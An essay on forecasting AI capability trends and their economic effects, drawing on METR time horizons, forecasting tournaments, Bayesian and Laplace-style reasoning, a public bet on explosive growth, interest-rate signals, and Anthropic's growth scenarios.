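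Whether something counts as a jump depends on the curve a researcher extends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the SS Great Eastern, a nineteenth-century ship that weighed about five times as much as any before it. The ship was about 400 years ahead of steady growth in the size of British warships, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic curve, which was closer to how warships had been growing. That curve also implied infinitely large ships by the late 1860s, but apparently nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

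The first non-stop transatlantic flight is a more useful example for thinking about AI, because fairly steady progress in aircraft produced a sudden jump in the speed of crossing the ocean. Ocean liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years. Aircraft were improving too, but they had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first non-stop flight was about four times as fast as the best liner.

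Someone who extended only the liner record would have missed the jump. Predicting it required following aircraft and knowing how far they needed to fly. Grace similarly argues that someone watching rockets could plausibly have predicted the intercontinental missile's effect on the record.

### Measuring AI by the length of tasks

When Karnofsky wrote in 2021 that there was no index of how transformative AI had become, forecasters had to extrapolate inputs such as computing power. They now also have a widely used measure of capability, METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines it as the time people typically take to complete tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, regardless of how long the AI takes.

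METR's testers time skilled people on a set of software tasks, run each AI system on the same tasks several times, and fit a curve to its successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the equation for the curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance that the AI completes a task that takes people t minutes, α reflects the AI's ability, and β measures how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. At a 50 percent chance the left side is zero, so the time horizon is t = 2^(α/β).

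If α is 3 and β is 0.5, the horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes, but the AI can't reliably do an hour's work. It completes about 73 percent of tasks that take people 16 minutes and 27 percent of tasks that take them a little over four hours. It has an 80 percent chance of success only on tasks that take people about 9 minutes or less.

In its original data, METR found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is growth of 3.3 times a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. According to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, this shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, or growth of about 7 times a year. Starting the trend in 2024 gives about 10 times a year, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*. The same post predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once companies were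 spending a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and could no longer increase that share so quickly.

Forecasts from the older trend were soon too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher notes that the trend implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of 2026, but that forecasts made a month earlier already felt much too conservative. The best model at the time of those forecasts, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6. Part of that rise could be measurement error, because METR's upper bound for Opus 4.5 was also about 12 hours, 2.3 times its central estimate.

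METR's latest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's summary, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

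### Signs that AI progress has sped up

In late 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

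Individual abilities can also move ahead of their trend. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI reviewed Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model available only to selected organisations. It found that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Seven months is far too short to count as a jump by AI Impacts' standard, but it is nearly two doublings in a field where horizons double in about four months. It also leaves people who defend computer systems about seven months less to prepare.

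If these estimates are right, the AI trend has changed pace twice in three years, which makes it harder to extend. Older data come from a period of slower progress, and recent data cover only a short time. Both changes were accelerations, so extending the older trend would have predicted too little progress, but this doesn't show that the next change will also be an acceleration.

Farmer and Lafond's results give a rough idea of the uncertainty. They found that faster-improving technologies also have larger shocks, with K equal to about three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. The error in a forecast, measured in years of progress, is then about:

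0.76 × √(τ + τ²/m)

For a forecast five years ahead from six years of data, the rule gives an error of about 2.3 years, or a little over three after allowing for runs of good and bad years. The rule comes from data on production costs, and AI may not follow it. If it does, a forecast that AI will reach some level in 2031 could easily be two or three years too early or too late.

### What the AI trend leaves out

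Some critics doubt METR's measurements. In its January set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

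This is reassuring for a forecaster because a factor of 2.3 is only about 1.2 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, it moves the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by about five months. An error in the doubling time would matter much more. ErnestScribbler notes that such an error could arise if the people who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled, which METR's public data can't rule out.

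Another problem is that a doubling may not always mean the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian find that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has units of equal size, the way temperature in degrees Celsius does. If so, an exponential curve may partly reflect the scale that researchers chose. This is a fair objection to claims about how fast AI is improving in general, but it matters less for forecasting when AI will be able to complete week-long software tasks.

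The tests also become too easy as models improve. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that leading benchmarks often reach their maximum useful score within two years of release. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR describes even its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, only weeks after the set was released. When a model can do almost everything in a test, its score is a poor measure of how much better it is than the previous model. METR can add harder tasks, but these take longer to create and to time, and each new set makes comparisons with older results less direct.

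A more serious doubt is whether software tasks represent other work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". But a computer can check the answers to the test's software tasks, which makes such tasks well suited to reinforcement learning. Choosing a research direction is harder to train for because it may take years to learn whether the choice was good. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

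Even in programming, test scores can overstate how much useful work AI does. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* reports that software project maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed a popular automated test, either for poor code quality or for ignoring the project's conventions. An employer would have to pay someone to find and fix those problems. This lowers the value of a given score, but it would slow the trend in useful work only if the rejection rate stayed high as models improved.

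Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation often works for tasks that AI can already do to some extent, but not for tasks it cannot yet do at all. For example, a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do did not mention programming, mathematics or answering questions, which were among AI's main uses by 2025. Several economists had assumed that future AI would be a better version of existing systems, and deep learning soon overtook their forecasts.

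For such tasks, Erdil suggests starting from the human brain, which shows that they can be done with a limited amount of computation. He estimates that AI companies can already match the brain's computing power and, for most tasks, the data a person learns from. They still lack an equally good learning method. He supposes that finding one would take between the amount of computation already spent on AI and 10^45 operations, the most that evolution could have used. That range covers at least 15 tenfold steps, and he treats each as equally likely to contain the answer. Computation should grow about a thousandfold, or three steps, by 2030, so the chance of success by then is about 3 in 15, or 20 percent. He halves this to 10 percent because the model may be wrong, then says the true figure should be significantly higher because companies can make up for a worse method with more computation.

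The estimate avoids treating today's abilities as a guide to future ones, but it depends almost entirely on the assumption that each step is equally likely, which nobody can check against past cases. Erdil's criticism of extrapolation is better supported than his alternative.

### Two trends that disagree

People who extend AI trends and people who extend economic trends use the same method but reach very different conclusions. The table assumes a starting horizon of 12 hours, a working month of 167 hours and a working year of 2,000 hours.

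| Trend | Recent pace | What follows if it continues |
|---|---|---|
| US income per person | 2% a year | Incomes 22% higher in ten years |
| AI time horizon since 2023 | doubles every 131 days | Month-long software tasks in 16 months, year-long ones in 32 |
| AI time horizon, 2019 to 2025 | doubles every 7 months | Month-long software tasks in 27 months, year-long ones in 52 |
| Effective computing power for AI | 10 times a year | 10 billion times as much in ten years |

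The last row comes from Genewein, Franklin and colleagues' *From AGI to ASI* (2026). They multiply the yearly gains from cheaper hardware (1.5 times), higher spending (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times), then round the result down. They also consider a slower case, in which the cost of running today's AI falls only fourfold each year. Work that costs $1 billion in computing now would then cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They think it is much harder to predict how extra computing power will affect ability, which could improve steadily, exponentially or at some rate in between.

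Some forecasters think AI trends imply an imminent break. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that, unless companies deliberately slow down, at some point in 2027 an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI researchers. If AI can then do research in other fields, one of the causes of the 2 percent growth trend will have changed, which extending that trend would not predict.

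People who expect steady economic growth and people who expect AI to cause a jump can each explain the other side's evidence. AI time horizons rose from seconds to hours between 2019 and 2026 without visibly changing economic growth, and earlier growth did not speed up when chips became millions of times more powerful, so further AI progress might not change growth either. But ocean liner speeds showed no sign of aircraft until 1919, so steady growth so far does not rule out a jump once AI passes some threshold.

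Forecasters can't settle this by choosing the trend with the better fit or the longer history. The growth series is longer, but it contains almost no information about AI that can do most mental work. The AI series do, but they don't cover hospitals, building sites or what people buy. Forecasting tournaments can show who predicts each series well, but someone still has to work out how one affects the other.

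For the Atlantic crossing, the connection was simple because an aircraft that could fly 1,600 miles would beat any ship. An economic forecast must specify which kinds of work limit total output and what AI must be able to do before firms will use it for that work. If weak links limit output, better programming alone will add little. If AI research can speed itself up and then spread to other fields, the same trend in capability could lead to explosive growth.

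Researchers have begun to measure one part of this connection. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's research. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the recent acceleration there. This estimate is more relevant to growth than a test score because it concerns the pace of real work, but it is uncertain. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative from the published version, and METR says that much of this evidence is open to more than one interpretation.

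AI research is also an unusually favourable case for AI. Much of the work is programming, and the staff are AI experts who can try out a new model before anyone else. Similar studies of hospitals or building firms would be better evidence about the whole economy. AI could double the pace of research, and patients could still wait as long for operations for years afterwards.

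## How much weight to give a possible break

Forecasters who have studied the same arguments about AI and growth can still give probabilities of a break that differ about tenfold. The best-documented example is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months in 2022. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about near-term events, and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers.

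Participants estimated the chance that world output would, in some year before 2100, be more than 15 percent above its previous peak. The organisers rewarded clear explanations and accurate guesses about the other group's forecasts, so everyone had a reason to learn the other side's best arguments. In Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), the economist Matt Clancy reports that the median superforecaster moved from 5 percent down to 2.5, while the median AI expert stayed at 25. (Clancy gives the sizes of the two groups the other way round.)

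The real gap may be smaller. According to Hadshar, the 25 percent is the median of just five AI experts, and the median for all experts was 19 percent. In a survey after the tournament, 23 AI experts gave a median of 5 percent and 78 superforecasters gave 3 percent. But that survey offered no reward for accuracy, and the AI experts' median for the same event was higher by 2070 (15 percent) than by 2100 (5 percent), which is inconsistent.

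In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The question was about survival rather than growth, but the project tested whether longer discussion would help. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Many participants did not attribute their changes to anything they had heard.

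Misunderstanding probably didn't cause the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. They also agreed about AI's abilities, with a median forecast in each group of about a 90 percent chance that AI will outperform people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. The two groups had chosen different reference classes before they began to discuss AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of large mammals, many of which died out after humans arrived.

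### Which group predicted AI better

Some of the tournament's questions now have answers. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened on four tests of AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
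| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four outcomes were independent, the probability of all four would be about 65 times higher under the experts' forecasts than under the superforecasters'. But better language models improve results on all four tests, so the outcomes were not independent and the experts' real advantage was much smaller.

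Their advantage also disappears when other subjects are included, with the two groups about equally accurate over all 38 questions with known answers. The experts were even more overoptimistic than the superforecasters about cheap green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. People who did well on these questions held no particular view about long-run risks. The results are a reason to trust the experts more about what AI will be able to do, but they help little in judging who is right about growth in 2060.

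### Starting beliefs and the strength of evidence

Clancy, who doubts that growth will explode, thinks the two sides fail to persuade each other because all their arguments are weak. Jones and Tonetti's model, for example, produces explosive growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others. Weak evidence should change people's minds only slightly, so they end up close to their prior, the probability they started with. In Clancy's view, priors come from a lifetime of evidence, almost none of it directly about AI.

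Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence would have to be. The rule is simplest in odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the break is coming than if it is not. Raising the chance of a break from 2.5 percent (odds of 1 to 39) to 25 percent (odds of 1 to 3) takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 39/3, or 13.

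Suppose machines began to take over 5 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, about three times the historical rate. If there were a 65 percent chance of seeing this shortly before a break and a 5 percent chance of seeing it otherwise, the likelihood ratio would be 13. The table shows how different ratios would change each prior.

| Prior | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 13 | Ratio of 350 |
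|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 5% | 11% | 25% | 90% |
| 25% | 40% | 63% | 81% | 99% |

Even when two people agree completely about the evidence and respond to it correctly, their estimates can still move further apart. In the table, the gap grows from 22.5 to 56 percentage points before it shrinks. So continued disagreement does not prove that anyone is being stubborn.

However, different priors can't be the whole explanation. The superforecasters halved their estimate, as if what they heard had been about twice as likely in a world with no break coming. Weak arguments should have barely moved them. The AI experts took part in the same tournament, and their median did not change. The two groups seem to have disagreed about how strong the arguments were, as well as about their priors.

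People's views of AI also respond to events. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* compares the first and eighth rounds of the institute's repeated panel survey. The share of experts who thought AI would most likely be the "technology of the century" rose from 38 to 53 percent. The superforecasters' most common answer moved from technology of the decade to technology of the century. Both groups shifted toward expecting a larger impact, but electricity could also be called a technology of the century, and US growth stayed at 2 percent.

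Priors are also open to argument. Growth in 1950 would have looked the same whether or not AI was going to transform the economy in the 2030s, so a lifetime of steady growth should be much weaker evidence against a break once someone accepts that AI may soon do most human work.

### Whether the dispute is about AI or about economics

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Cunningham collected published forecasts and sorted them into those of AI insiders and those of economists and institutions. The collection includes a 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. Insiders expect far more. Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei on growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner on 30 percent or more, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas on an economy that doubles in a year. According to AI Frontiers' *The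 Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), published forecasts of AI's contribution to growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points a year.

Cunningham argues that the forecasters mostly share the same economic logic but disagree on whether transformative AI will arrive. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* by asking about AI progress and its economic effects separately. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed economists, AI experts from industry and policy, superforecasters and the US public. They described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked for growth forecasts under each scenario. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. The table gives median forecasts of annual US growth.

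| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance on average. Progress since the survey closed may have raised that figure, but a higher figure would hardly change their growth forecasts, because the median economist would expect growth of about 3.5 percent even if rapid progress were certain. Karger and colleagues find that the experts disagree about the long run mostly over what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less over how fast AI will improve. Coey similarly thinks the two camps are divided mainly by how seriously they take bottlenecks.

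The answers also varied much more within each group than between groups. AI experts and economists gave the same median for the late 2020s, which is surprising given the insiders' predictions above. People who publish a forecast of 30 percent growth probably hold stronger views than most of their colleagues. But only about 3 percent of the invited experts completed the survey, and they may not be typical either.

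Median forecasts don't show the views of people who expect a break. When Karger and colleagues pooled the individual forecasts to show the spread, they capped growth at 10 percent so that a few extreme answers would not dominate. Some AI experts had given forecasts well above the cap. Capping is a sensible way to measure ordinary disagreement, but it removes the size of the highest forecasts, which matter most for explosive growth.

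### Estimating the chance of something that has not happened

Someone with no theory of AI could start from the historical record alone. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what to expect of an event that has never occurred in n trials. Suppose that before the first trial, every possible chance per trial from 0 to 100 percent seemed equally likely. The probability that the event also fails to occur in the next m trials is then:

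(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

Growth in US income per person has gone about 150 years without a break. The formula gives a 151/158 chance of no break in the next seven years, so the chance of a break is about 4 percent. Over the 74 years to 2100, that chance rises to about 33 percent.

Those figures cover any lasting change in growth, including a slowdown or a rise to 3 percent, so the chance of explosive growth should be lower. On the other hand, the calculation uses no information about AI and assumes a break is equally likely every year, whereas a break caused by AI would be much more likely in some decades than in others. The count also begins after growth had already sped up, which makes a break look less likely.

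The answer depends heavily on what counts as a trial. Laplace's method also works for records that contain breaks, and the table compares three ways of counting trials.

| What counts as a trial | Record | Chance of a break |
|---|---|---|
| A year since about 1870 | 150 trials, no breaks | 4.4% in the next seven years |
| A year since farming began | 12,000 trials, two breaks | 0.2% in the next seven years |
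| A major invention since 1870 | 5 trials, no breaks | 14% for AI |

The count of five inventions is only an example, but it fits the question better than counting years because inventions are what might cause the break. It still treats AI as one more invention like electricity, which is disputed. The 4 percent is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about AI, but everyone who makes these forecasts knows something about it.

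### A bet at 4 to 1

In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet that US income per person would grow by at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. Benjamin Moll, who doubts that the economy will meet the conditions for such growth, took the other side with Andrew Ho. MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Albanie and Cohen each staked $25,000, and Ho staked $100,000 against each of them (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026).

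MacAskill's side wins if real GDP per person in any quarter is at least 15 percent above the highest level recorded up to a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession does not count. The parties also agreed to count only humans in the population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems.

Someone who risks $1 to win $4 gains on average if the chance of winning, p, is above 20 percent, the point where 4p equals 1 − p. If both sides want to make money, MacAskill's side must think the chance is higher than 20 percent and Moll's side must think it is lower. The odds don't show by how much, since Moll could have accepted them with an estimate of 1 percent or 15 percent.

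The value of money complicates this further. If the US economy grew by 15 percent in a year, most investors would probably be much richer, and an extra dollar would mean less to them. If it meant half as much, taking the fast-growth side would be worthwhile only if 2p were greater than 1 − p, which requires p to be above 33 percent. Moll could sensibly take his side even if he thought the chance was 30 percent, because if he lost, the dollars he paid would matter less to him.

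If MacAskill wins, however, Moll's $40,000 goes to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks. That money might be worth more in a world of explosive growth, or it might come too late. All the amounts rise with inflation. Nobody has to set money aside, so each party also relies on the others to pay after a few years that could be very disruptive. Some of them may simply enjoy a public bet. The 20 percent is therefore a rough dividing line between two small groups of confident people.

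The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 25 percent chance of 15 percent growth by 2100, and MacAskill's side now seems to give a similar chance by 2033. The tournament asked about world output, while the bet is about the United States, which produces roughly a quarter of that output. Growth of 15 percent there and 3 percent elsewhere would make world growth only 6 percent. This makes the bet easier to win, but not by enough to explain a deadline 67 years earlier.

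### What interest rates might reveal

Investors make a much larger bet on future growth when they buy long-term bonds. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that long-term real interest rates (rates after subtracting inflation) would be much higher if investors expected transformative AI. People have less reason to save and more reason to borrow if they expect to be far richer, and no reason to save if they expect AI to kill everyone. Borrowers would have to offer higher interest in both cases.

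A simple version of the theory shows how large the effect should be. Assume that people discount the future by 1 percent a year out of impatience, and that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. Let p be the chance that incomes grow by 15 percent a year for the next ten years instead of 2 percent. The ten-year real interest rate, r, then satisfies:

1/(1 + r)¹⁰ = (1/1.01)¹⁰ × ((1 − p)/1.02¹⁰ + p/1.15¹⁰)

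| Chance of 15 percent growth | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 7.5% |

On these assumptions, investors who agreed with the odds in the bet would push real rates up by about 1.6 points, which people would notice. A 5 percent chance would add only 0.4 points, which a change in government borrowing could easily hide. Low interest rates could therefore show that investors do not consider a break likely, but not whether they put the chance at 5 percent or at zero.

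Chow and colleagues test the link between growth and interest rates with inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Over periods of 10 to 20 years, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth. They find similar results using inflation forecasts from 89 countries. They acknowledge that the observations in the four-country comparison are not independent, and their conclusion contradicts some other recent research. Growth varied by a few percentage points in all these data, so applying the relationship to growth of 15 or 30 percent is another extrapolation.

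The theory also assumes that savers expect to share in the growth. Someone who thinks AI will take their job has a strong reason to save more, which would push interest rates down. If many workers saved more for this reason, rates might stay low even with explosive growth on the way. Rates could also rise for unrelated reasons, such as larger government deficits, and falsely suggest that such growth is coming.

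Bond investors may also have thought little about AI. A trader who knew a break was coming in ten years could profit by betting against long-term bonds, but might have to hold the bet through years of losses before other investors agreed. I expect bond prices to reflect a coming break only as the evidence for it becomes public.

Share prices are harder to interpret. Faster growth raises future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today, and a risk of extinction also lowers share prices. The economist Tyler Cowen has challenged people who worry about AI to make forecasts that investors could act on. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, replies that the advice he hears from these people is mostly to buy shares, including those of the chip maker Nvidia. They expect AI to transform the economy before it does anything worse, so they make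 the same trades as the optimists.

### Forecasting with a break in view

A forecaster can make one forecast in which the trend continues and another in which it breaks, and assign a probability to each. Suppose income starts at 100 and, over the next ten years, has a 90 percent chance of growing by 2 percent a year and a 10 percent chance of growing by 15 percent a year. It ends at 122 in the first case and 405 in the second.

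The probability-weighted average of the two incomes is 150, which requires growth of about 4.2 percent a year, a rate this forecaster does not expect in either case. Averaging the growth rates instead gives 3.3 percent a year and an income of 138. Either average alone would mislead a reader, so it is more informative to report that income will probably be about 122, with a 1 in 10 chance of about 405.

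Scenarios serve the same purpose when there are more than two possibilities. Korinek and colleagues at the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published three for the United States in September 2026. The growth rates in the table come from these scenarios, as quoted in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026).

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
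|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |

In the extreme scenario, a forecast of GDP alone would leave out most of what people would need to prepare for. AI does almost half of today's mental work by 2030. Unemployment reaches 12 percent overall and 18 percent among people in management, professional, sales and office jobs. Their wages are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in other jobs are 34 percent higher. Labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent.

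Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, so anyone who wants a combined forecast has to supply their own. The next table shows combined forecasts for three sets of weights.

| Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 18% | 2% | 3.2% |
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 4.6% |
| 30% | 40% | 30% | 7.5% |

In the second row, the average is close to the substantial scenario, although this forecaster gives that scenario only a 30 percent chance. A third of the average comes from the extreme scenario, which has a 10 percent chance. A small change in the weight on an extreme outcome can therefore move the average more than a larger change in the weights on likely ones.

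Growth could be faster than in the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid progress in robotics, and research speeds up growth only a little in their model, so the model cannot produce the feedback loop behind most forecasts of explosive growth. They also leave out catastrophes. A careful forecaster would keep some probability for outcomes outside all three scenarios. The Bennett School of Public Policy notes that studies like this one mostly cover how much AI could help the economy produce, and that few cover what people would want the extra output for.

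Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI's likely abilities, use and effects at work. When they put the median answers into their model, the result was close to the substantial scenario. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lets readers enter their own assumptions. Almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so growth figures for 2026 and 2027 will give little reason to change the weight on each scenario.

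Some decisions require more precise weights than others. Suppose an unemployment insurance system that expands automatically in a crisis would cost a government $1 billion and save $50 billion if a break came. The system is worth building if the chance of a break is above 2 percent, so the median superforecaster and the median AI expert in the tournament should both support it. If it cost $10 billion, it would be worth building only if the chance were above 20 percent, and they would disagree. A government can therefore begin with cheap precautions before forecasters agree on how likely a break is.
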